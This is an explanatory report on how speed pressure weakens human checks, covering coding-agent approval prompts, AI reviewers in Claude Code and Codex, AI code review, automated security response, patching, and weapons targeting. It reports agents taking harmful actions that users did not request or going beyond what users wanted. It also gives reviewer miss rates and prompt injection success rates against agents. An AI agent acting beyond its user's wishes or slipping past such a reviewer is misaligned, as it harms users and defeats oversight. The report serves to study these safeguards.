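Human approval is much slower than any of these filters, and it has been cut back more. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex, both used to keep a human in the loop. Claude Code asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Codex worked freely inside a sandbox, an enclosed area of the computer with no internet access, and asked the user before doing anything outside it.

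Claude Code users approved 93% of the agent's requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless. Anthropic suspects that many clicked without reading, because users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. The comparison is imperfect because users may reject a safe plan when they prefer a different design.

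Many users also turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets any Python program run without approval.

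People give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) rather than 5%. These users have moved from being in the loop, where they approve each action, to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and step in when needed, as traders did when computers replaced paper orders.

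Anthropic plausibly sees the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but they don't show how often a user stopped something dangerous. Users most often interrupted to give technical information or a correction (32% of cases), and in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted a file. People who have used the product for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who stopped using it after ten.

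Users mostly complain about tedium and lost working time. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) draws on Anthropic's interviews with staff at three customers. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, did not want to "sit there and click approve all the time". He usually runs three or four agents at once, and one of them worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes. Someone would have had to stay awake to approve its commands. None of the interviewees mentioned a competitor working faster.

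### The automatic reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced most of the prompts with a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions. Actions still wait for the reviewer's decision, so this is a blocking check, but a person no longer carries it out.

Anthropic's version, auto mode, lets the agent read files freely and edit files inside the user's project without a review. Anthropic exempts these edits because reviewing them would slow down routine coding, and because the user can inspect and undo them later. This is one of the clearest cases of a company reducing latency by replacing a check that blocks an action with one that happens afterward.

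Most other actions go to the reviewer, a model that first gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action and is instructed to block if in doubt. It reasons through the case at length and decides again only if the first answer is yes. Anthropic tested this process on 10,000 actions from its employees' real work and on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
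|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked by mistake | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage weakens the check, since it releases some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. Anthropic accepted more misses so that the reviewer would block fewer harmless actions. Saving time can't be the reason, because the extra reasoning takes longer.

OpenAI's reviewer examines only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Without the reviewer, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer caught 90.3% of cases in which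 an agent went beyond what the user wanted.

The reviewer can't detect a harmful action that stays inside the sandbox. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's user documentation, also warns that the reviewer can make mistakes. If the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, Codex abandons the turn. Some requests still go to a person, including the agent's requests to operate other applications on the user's computer.

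### Do they catch more than people?

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one ordinary approval prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which part of their behaviour the study was measuring. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command, while the agent's auto mode blocked it in 937 cases (89%).

The testers also became less careful during a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after seeing at least 50 prompts. This is good evidence of fatigue, and it suggests that human approval can lose most of its value while still taking as much time.

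However, the testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than engineers protecting their company's database. Anthropic itself wrote earlier in 2026 that auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends human review for risky changes to systems that customers depend on. Some users follow that advice, including Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who told Vorwerck that he goes back to checking each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure.

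Data from real sessions support the experiment's result but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The firm made 720 attempts against each combination of model and settings. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so auto mode added little to the models' own resistance.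 The reviewer made a bigger difference for OpenAI's model, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded without it. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

All of these figures come from companies that sell the products and benefit when agents can run for longer. Still, not every prompt that disappeared was a lost check. A quarter of sessions began with no prompts at all, and for those sessions an automatic reviewer is a large improvement, even if it misses 17% of dangerous actions.

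### Code that people no longer read

Once a change is written, software companies normally ask a second programmer to review it before they add it to the product. Agents have made this harder by producing code faster than people can read it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, warned that the volume of code would outgrow thorough human review and proposed automated review as part of the answer.

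*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when it labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

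The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company mostly coped by using AI reviewers:

| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

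People approved about half of all changes without comment, a share that barely moved. The typical reviewer approved twice as many changes without comment as before, but still commented on about three a month. Reviewers probably spent less time on each change, although a silent approval may follow a careful reading.

The changes that people examined closely took longer to complete after the volume increased. Before then, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written comment took more than about 63 hours from the first code to completion. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all changes, the equivalent threshold peaked at about 66 hours, then fell because more changes skipped this kind of review.

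The company did not see an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These results give some reassurance, but the share of reversals can fall even when a team has to undo more work. He and colleagues estimate that, for a developer with typical AI use in April 2026, the number of changes had grown to 1.8 times its earlier level and the number of reversals to 1.4 times. A team that once made 100 changes, five of them reversals, would now make 180, seven of them reversals, and the share would fall from 5% to 3.9%. Reversals also reflect only the faults that somebody notices, and a security hole or a tangled design can stay hidden for years. The company may also have used AI for its safer changes.

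This is one company, and it adopted AI more eagerly than most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI, found a smaller gap in review rates but a large fall in how much reviewers comment. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable use of AI, the same as in early 2024. For changes with detectable AI use, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for the AI changes and to 46% for the rest. The survey could identify AI use only where it had left traces, so some of the rest were probably AI-written too.

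Some companies have let AI give the final approval to code changes. *Code review bottlenecks*, by the software company Assembled, describes how the company first automatically approved changes that affected only tests. There were only a few of these each week, so it built a system in which an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model review each change separately. Another agent, running on the same OpenAI model, then applies the company's rules and decides whether the change can go ahead without a person's approval.

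### Is anyone racing?

Latency pressure requires a rival who gains by being faster. Such rivals are rare in ordinary coding, since a company seldom loses a contract because its agent waited 30 seconds for approval. In the condition for dropping a check, the gain from winning more races is therefore close to zero. People drop the checks anyway because carrying them out takes time and attention, which the condition leaves out.

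OpenAI's parallel checks and Microsoft's asynchronous filter were clearly meant to reduce delay. If the filters took no time, nobody would have a reason to use either option. But users would dislike waiting for a reply just as much if no competing product existed. Approval prompts are different, because answering them 50 times a day would be tedious even if they didn't slow the agent down.

The slower check sometimes saves money on computing. A blocking filter stops a bad request before the model starts work, whereas with a parallel filter the customer pays for work on requests that then fail the check. OpenAI gives this saving as a reason to choose the blocking setting. Cost is also why Anthropic's reviewer starts with a one-word answer and reasons at length only about actions it has flagged. Most actions never reach that second stage, so Anthropic could keep the review without paying for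 lengthy reasoning about every action. In August 2026 the company stopped charging most subscribers for the reviewer's extra tokens, which removed one reason for them to switch it off.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the pressure came from an internal output target, and the scarce resource was reviewers' time. A three-day review reduces a programmer's output only when there are too few reviewers to keep up, because otherwise the programmer can start something else while waiting. Competition with other companies may have inspired this target and similar orders elsewhere, but the study provides no evidence of this.

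Competition between AI products could also weaken checks indirectly, because customers can leave an assistant that feels slow, much as trading firms left brokers that insisted on checks. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention losing customers when they explain their changes, but companies seldom publicise such losses. Competition can also favour stronger checks. Anthropic published the prompt injection results to show that its agent was safer than OpenAI's, and it would have had little reason to do so if customers cared only about speed.

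Real latency pressure is most likely among agents that compete for something only one of them can have, such as an underpriced share or the last concert ticket. Even a one-second automatic review could make an agent lose. Most of the data on approvals comes from coding agents because people use agents most for software. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic measured in early 2026, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

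## Does the speed of attack push people out of cyber defence and weapons decisions?

The speed of attack has already pushed people out of some defensive decisions. Security software disconnects infected computers without human approval, and missile-defence systems can fire without a person approving each shot, because approval might come after the damage. There is much less evidence that the same pressure has weakened the testing of software updates or shortened the review of military targets.

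### How these races differ from trading

A trading firm that loses a race usually loses a few pounds, and it can leave the market if racing becomes too dangerous. Exchanges can make every trader follow the same rules and cancel some mistaken trades. By contrast, a company can't opt out of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock its files and demand payment, and a ship that reacts too late to a missile may sink. Nobody can make an attacker wait for approval or undo a missile strike.

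A check does no harm if it finishes before the attacker's next step, because the defender is racing against that step and not against a rival sending the same order. For a defender, the "prize" in the condition for dropping a check is the damage that a faster response prevents.

Suppose security software raises an alarm about a computer, and an employee needs ten minutes to approve disconnecting it. If the attack is real, waiting raises the chance that it spreads through the company from 5% to 25%, and a spread costs $1 million. One alarm in 100 is false, and disconnecting a healthy computer wastes $1,000 of work. Per alarm, acting at once saves an average of $198,000 (99% × 20% × $1 million) and wastes $10. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why companies automate this kind of action first. A mistake costs little and staff can reverse it by reconnecting the computer, whereas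 nobody can recall a missile that a battery has fired at a friendly aircraft.

### How quickly do attackers move?

When a software maker discloses a security flaw, it normally publishes a fix, called a patch. Attackers can study the announcement and the patch to learn how to break into unpatched computers. Defenders get the same information, but they may want to test the patch before installing it, since a faulty one can crash their systems.

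In the third quarter of 2026, the security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers had begun to exploit. On average, exploitation began three days after disclosure, and in 71% of cases it began within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). A customer that spent a week testing each patch would have installed most of them after attacks had begun.

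However, attackers ignore most flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) summarises figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, but Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year. The security firm VulnCheck counted more, 1,363 exploited flaws out of 100,000, but that is still under 1.4%. Defenders who can identify the few dangerous flaws can rush those patches and test the rest as usual.

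Patches for some flaws come too late to prevent the first attacks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before the patch came out. The figure comes from investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, and differs from Rapid7's partly because it measures time from the patch rather than from disclosure.

Attackers can move faster still once they are inside a network. Some criminals specialise in breaking in, then hand their access to another group, which may install ransomware. The median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The second group does not necessarily do any damage in those 22 seconds, but defenders can no longer count on having several hours between the break-in and the main attack.

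AI explains only part of this. The handover became faster largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher attributes most successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026 described attackers using AI.

### Security software that acts without approval

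Microsoft's security software for computers, Defender for Endpoint, originally required a member of staff to approve every action against a suspected threat. Microsoft first made full automation the default for new customers, then in early 2021 did the same for customers who had signed up to test new features. In *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, a post on the company's blog, israelcohen (2021) explained that waiting for approval could lose "valuable time" in which malicious software might do damage and spread. This is one of the clearest cases outside trading of a company removing a blocking check because an adversary could act during the wait.

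Microsoft had also made the software more accurate and added a way to undo its actions, so people could correct mistakes afterwards instead of approving actions beforehand. Microsoft reported that customers using full automation had 40% more malicious files removed than other customers. But customers chose their own settings, and the figure does not measure how many harmless files the software removed by mistake.

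In 2026, Microsoft gave its security software the power to cut a computer off from the network. The company describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team, in which the software isolated a computer 128 seconds after raising its first serious alerts. The decision to isolate it took 102 seconds and carrying it out took another 26. Microsoft says a "human-in-the-loop delay" could have let the attacker steal passwords and gain a lasting foothold.

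The software spent 102 of those seconds analysing the alerts, so an expert already watching the screen might have added little delay by approving the action. But a small team can't have an expert watching at all hours, and a request that arrives at 3 a.m. may wait until morning. The delay probably depends more on whether anyone is available than on how quickly they decide.

Staff remain on the loop after the software isolates a computer, because the isolation expires after a time and they can end it earlier. Microsoft says the software acts only at a confidence level at which it is right 99% of the time. That is a good rate for a single office computer, but the remaining 1% becomes a problem if the software takes many actions at once or an attacker causes the mistakes on purpose.

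Marcio Enriquez tested that second danger in a SANS Institute research paper, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). Enriquez simulated an attack on a network with 18 user accounts. The automatic defences disabled all 18, including an administrator's, and left the network unusable. An attacker could therefore turn a fast defence against its owner. Enriquez also described a real incident in 2025 in which staff mistook the software's own actions for a spreading attack and called in senior managers.

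Microsoft did not comment on the paper. It advises customers to leave the feature on but lets them exempt chosen users and devices. Exempting administrators' accounts would be a sensible compromise, since disabling those does the most harm. According to Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)*, a person must still approve most actions in the company's email security product by default, although customers can now switch some of them to automatic.

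### Patches installed in a hurry

Testing a patch before installing it is also a blocking check. Attackers read the patch announcement too, so defenders face latency pressure, measured in days, to shorten the testing. In June 2026, the US cyber defence agency, CISA, gave civilian federal agencies three calendar days to deal with the most dangerous flaws. Its deadlines for flaws already under attack had mostly been 14 to 21 days, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026). CISA (2026) explained that AI might further reduce the time between a patch and the first attack.

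Agencies can follow the order without skipping tests. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that an agency can disable a vulnerable system or take it off the internet instead of patching it. The agency loses the use of the system, but its staff gain time to test the patch. The order also lets agencies postpone patches for less dangerous flaws. In October, CISA again set a deadline of a few days, this time for flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws, but *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the extent of successful attacks was unclear.

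Faster attacks have not made most organisations faster at patching, because defenders also need enough staff to do the work. The telecoms company Verizon found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws detected on their systems, according to *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026). The security company Zafran adds that the share was 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation also had more of these flaws, 16 instead of 11.

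Some people seem to be skipping tests. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes Yuval Itzchakov, chief technology officer of a security company, as saying that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". He was describing a general pattern and did not name an organisation that had done this.

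He was speaking after a series of outages in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, and two days later a network fault led to the longest nationwide halt to American flights in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems the following week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported for the Associated Press that organisations were racing to patch flaws found with AI, and that the rush could cause new faults. But the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

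The known details only weakly support the idea that hurried patching caused the outages. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, so at least part of the problem was months old. JPMorgan blamed a software bug. The NSA's outage is the best candidate, because Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some of the agency's systems did not restart properly after patching that followed the PHP alert. The agency said the outage happened during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both statements could be true, but neither shows that anyone skipped a test.

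The number of patches may matter as much as the hurry. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. If one patch in 1,000 causes a serious fault, a customer who installs 60 has about a 6% chance of at least one such fault, and a customer who installs 1,200 has about a 70% chance, even if the patches are tested just as carefully.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

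The best-documented failure of a fast security update happened on 19 July 2024, when the American company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike sells software that runs deep inside a computer's operating system to detect attacks. It released the update at 4:09 a.m. UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

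CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company sent updates to customers. New versions of the software went through automatic and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to a few early customers and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike used a quicker route for new descriptions of attackers' behaviour, designed to respond to threats "at operational speed". A program called the Content Validator checked these files, and CrowdStrike then sent them out without a staged release.

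The faulty file used a feature that expected 21 pieces of information, while the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the software had never needed to read it. The 19 July file required a particular value, so the software tried to read a 21st piece that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the validator also assumed that the software would supply 21 pieces, so it approved the file. The company's earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they too accepted any value in the last field. Adding more files of the same kind to those tests would not have revealed it. Sending the update to a small group of computers first would probably have exposed the fault, because the real software would have tried to read the file.

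CrowdStrike may have left out the staged release to save time, but it does not say so. It built the quick route for speed and used fewer checks on it, which is consistent with latency pressure. It says it relied on a test from March, the validator and four earlier files that had worked. The update was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques, and CrowdStrike did not describe any attack that it had to stop that morning. An hour's delay would probably have done customers very little harm.

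CrowdStrike later began releasing its rapid updates in stages and let customers choose when to receive them. It could evidently accept some delay and stay in business, so competition with attackers had not forced it to omit the check.

### Why missile defence became automatic

The case for removing human approval is much stronger in missile defence. A missile flying just above the sea may stay hidden behind the horizon until it is about 25 kilometres from a ship. It then arrives in 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, or in 25 seconds at 1,000 metres a second. The crew must detect it, identify it and fire early enough for their own missile or gun to reach it. Several missiles arriving together leave even less time for each decision.

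Navies and armies therefore gave some defensive weapons an automatic mode, in which the computer identifies threats and fires unless a person stops it. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, researchers who have worked on American policy for autonomous weapons, counted at least 30 countries with such weapons in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015). The person is on the loop, but 25 seconds is very little time to notice a mistake and intervene.

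The American Patriot system, which fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles, shows how this can go wrong. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The Patriot computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar because the jet's path matched the general description of one.

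The British military's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, identified several causes. The computer's description of such missiles was too broad, and the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot unit lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air. Their training had focused on general threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

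The crew had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was coming towards them. They were in the loop and approved the shot. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The delay would then have saved two lives, but if the target had been a real missile, the same delay could have killed the crew.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

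The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft worked badly and that Patriot units received too little information from the rest of the air defence network. It also criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the way the army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so almost everything the crews saw was friendly.

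The board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training. The Pentagon could therefore let the system act automatically during a heavy attack and require more human judgement when many friendly aircraft were in the air, instead of choosing between full automation and slow approval of every shot. It is hard to recognise which situation applies and change the setting in time.

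More human control does not always prevent mistakes. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The crew had only a few minutes to decide and were already fighting Iranian gunboats.

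### Could a war start like a flash crash?

Some researchers fear that automatic weapons could start or widen a war before political leaders can react. They call this a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010. In Scharre's version of the argument, each military can test its own weapons but not against an enemy's secret software, so neither side knows how the two systems will interact. In the flash crash, an exchange stopped trading for five seconds, but nobody has the authority to stop two armies in the same way.

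Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer make a similar argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Suppose two countries' armed drones patrol close together during a crisis, and one drone's software mistakes a flash of sunlight for a missile launch. It fires, the other side's drones fire back, and each system treats the enemy's response as proof of an attack. A commander could prevent this by making the drones wait for approval, but drones that wait may not survive a real attack. Both sides therefore have a reason to remove the check, which puts them in the same prisoner's dilemma as the two trading firms.

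In *When speed kills* (2019), Horowitz agrees that fear of a quick defeat could lead governments to give weapons more freedom, or to strike first. But he also notes that commanders want weapons they can control, and that an unreliable weapon can harm their own forces. This gives them a reason for caution, like a trading firm that expects to lose more from errors than it gains from speed. The comparison works best when commanders recognise the danger, which they may not do if accidents are rare.

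Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay are more sceptical about fast robotic wars. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that AI can predict, for example, whether an object is a tank, but that people still have to decide what they want to achieve and which risks to accept. War also provides poor data, because enemies hide and deceive. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armies that use AI to depend more on human judgement and to face plenty of delay and disagreement.

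Physical limits also weaken the comparison with trading. A faulty program can send thousands of orders a second, but drones have to fly to their targets, and they run out of ammunition. A clash that begins in seconds could still take hours to become a war, giving leaders time to call it off. But they might not if people had died and each side believed the other had fired first. The comparison is strongest for forces that are already close together.

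No known war has started this way, so most of the evidence comes from theory and exercises. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is. A person's doubt may have helped in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

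### Maven and the school in Minab

The 2026 war on Iran raised a different question, about how carefully people review targets that software helps them find. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February. The American military used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines information from many sources and helps staff choose targets. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

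That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but it does not mean that anyone reviewed a target in 86 seconds. Many people can work on different targets at once, and planners may have approved some targets weeks before the war.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

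Maven reportedly used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. Even if a human made the final decision, the review may have been inadequate. The Patriot crew made the final decision to fire at the Tornado, but they relied on a computer's wrong classification and had only a minute to question it.

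The public evidence does not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, how long anyone spent reviewing it, or whether the reviewers saw recent images. It also does not show that rivalry over speed shortened the review. The military may have wanted to destroy Iranian missiles before Iran could launch them, which would be latency pressure. It may also have wanted to hit many targets with limited staff. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that an American army unit using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. A reduction that large could leave fewer people to notice an error, even if nobody were in a hurry.

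The school was also a fixed building that could not launch missiles. If the officials are right that the intelligence was out of date, the military could have checked the building against new images before the war began, without slowing any response to an Iranian attack. A longer review on the day of the strike would have helped only if the reviewers had looked at newer information.

### What the rules require

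The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them.

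The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" while an operator supervises them. These weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, such as realistic testing. American policy therefore accepts speed as a reason to let a defensive weapon fire by itself. The Pentagon's deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, so an arms race could weaken that check.

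The commitment to human control is clearer for nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

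US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even if both governments accept Bessent's wording, "involved" could mean that a person approves each shot, watches a weapon that fires by itself, or only sets the weapon's limits in advance.

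Each government would also find it hard to confirm that the other was keeping its promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but a single software setting may determine whether a weapon waits for approval. A country could show inspectors a weapon that waits, then switch it to automatic during a crisis, when the pressure to react quickly is greatest.

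## Could imposed delays or batching work outside stock exchanges?

Imposed delays already work in a few places outside stock exchanges. The betting exchange Betfair delays bets placed during a match, and trading improved when it lengthened the delay. On Arbitrum, a blockchain network, an auction for a head start partly replaced the race to be first, but three firms won almost every auction and many of their transactions still failed. AI agents on the open internet have no common operator that could make them wait.

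### What a delay needs

In the earlier example of two AI agents competing for concert tickets, either agent risked losing the tickets if it stopped to ask its owner for approval. The box office could remove this risk by collecting requests for an hour and drawing the winner at random. An agent could then consult its owner without reducing its chance of getting the tickets, as long as the answer came within the hour.

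This works only if every buyer has to go through the box office. If a resale site offers the same seat for immediate purchase, the agents will race there instead. Buyers also have to trust the box office's clock, since anyone who can get a late request accepted has an advantage again. Finally, someone needs a reason to keep the wait when customers complain, and the authority to impose it. In war, nobody has that authority over both sides. A stock exchange controls its own clock and access to its own market, but it competes with faster exchanges.

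An agent can also improve its odds in a random draw by entering under many names. With 100 names against a rival's one, it wins 99% of the time, so the box office has to know who is behind each request.

### Betfair's delay on bets during play

Betfair customers bet against each other, with one offering odds and another accepting them. A spectator in the stadium sees a goal several seconds before television viewers do, and could accept odds that are now out of date. Betfair therefore holds each new bet for a few seconds during play, but lets customers immediately cancel offers that no one has accepted yet. According to Betfair's help glossary, as quoted on a horse-racing forum, the delay gives people a chance to cancel after a major event such as a goal.

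The delay has to be long enough for the people it protects to react. Suppose the spectator bets one second after the goal, while a viewer at home sees the goal at four seconds and withdraws their offer at six. With a three-second delay, the spectator's bet goes through at four seconds and wins. With an eight-second delay, the bet isn't processed until nine seconds, after the viewer has withdrawn the offer.

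Brown and Yang (2012) found in *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* that spreads narrowed and more money was on offer when Betfair lengthened its delays. Customers also placed orders more often and traded more overall, which suggests that the longer delays did not drive them away. However, they had few good alternatives, because Betfair was by far the largest betting exchange.

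The study measured trading conditions but did not measure how much bettors spent on fast information or how carefully they checked their bets. Still, Betfair's delay is more promising for human checks than stock exchange delays, because a person can notice a mistake and react within a few seconds.

### Holding suspicious payments

British banks can also delay a payment to investigate it. Most bank transfers in Britain arrive within seconds, and a criminal who tricks someone into making one can quickly move the money on. The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, which took effect that October, let the payer's bank hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. The limit was previously the end of the next business day.

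To delay a payment, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must need the time to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. It must normally tell the customer about the delay, and it must cover any resulting interest or charges. The power covers only sterling payments within the United Kingdom, so a criminal can try to persuade the victim to pay another way, such as with cryptocurrency.

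This delay allows a slow blocking check on a few payments while the rest go through at full speed. The law permits the hold but does not require it. Banks have another reason to use it, because since 7 October 2024 they have had to reimburse most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 each. The paying and receiving banks split the cost equally. Because both rules began in the same month, a later fall in fraud would not show how much the holds had achieved on their own.

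### Polymarket's changing delays

Polymarket, a prediction market, lets customers bet on whether the price of bitcoin will rise or fall over the next five or 15 minutes. The price keeps changing on other exchanges, so offers on Polymarket quickly go out of date. The data company Dune found that the shorter the market, the larger the share of bots among the traders accepting offers.

Polymarket first tried fees, and in January 2026 began charging traders who accept offers in its 15-minute cryptocurrency markets. It shares the money with traders who post offers. At first the fee peaked at 1.56% when both outcomes were equally likely, so a fast trader who expected to gain only 1% from an outdated offer at those odds had no reason to take it. Chepkova (2026) reported that Polymarket wanted to neutralise latency arbitrage, in *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term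 Crypto Markets*.

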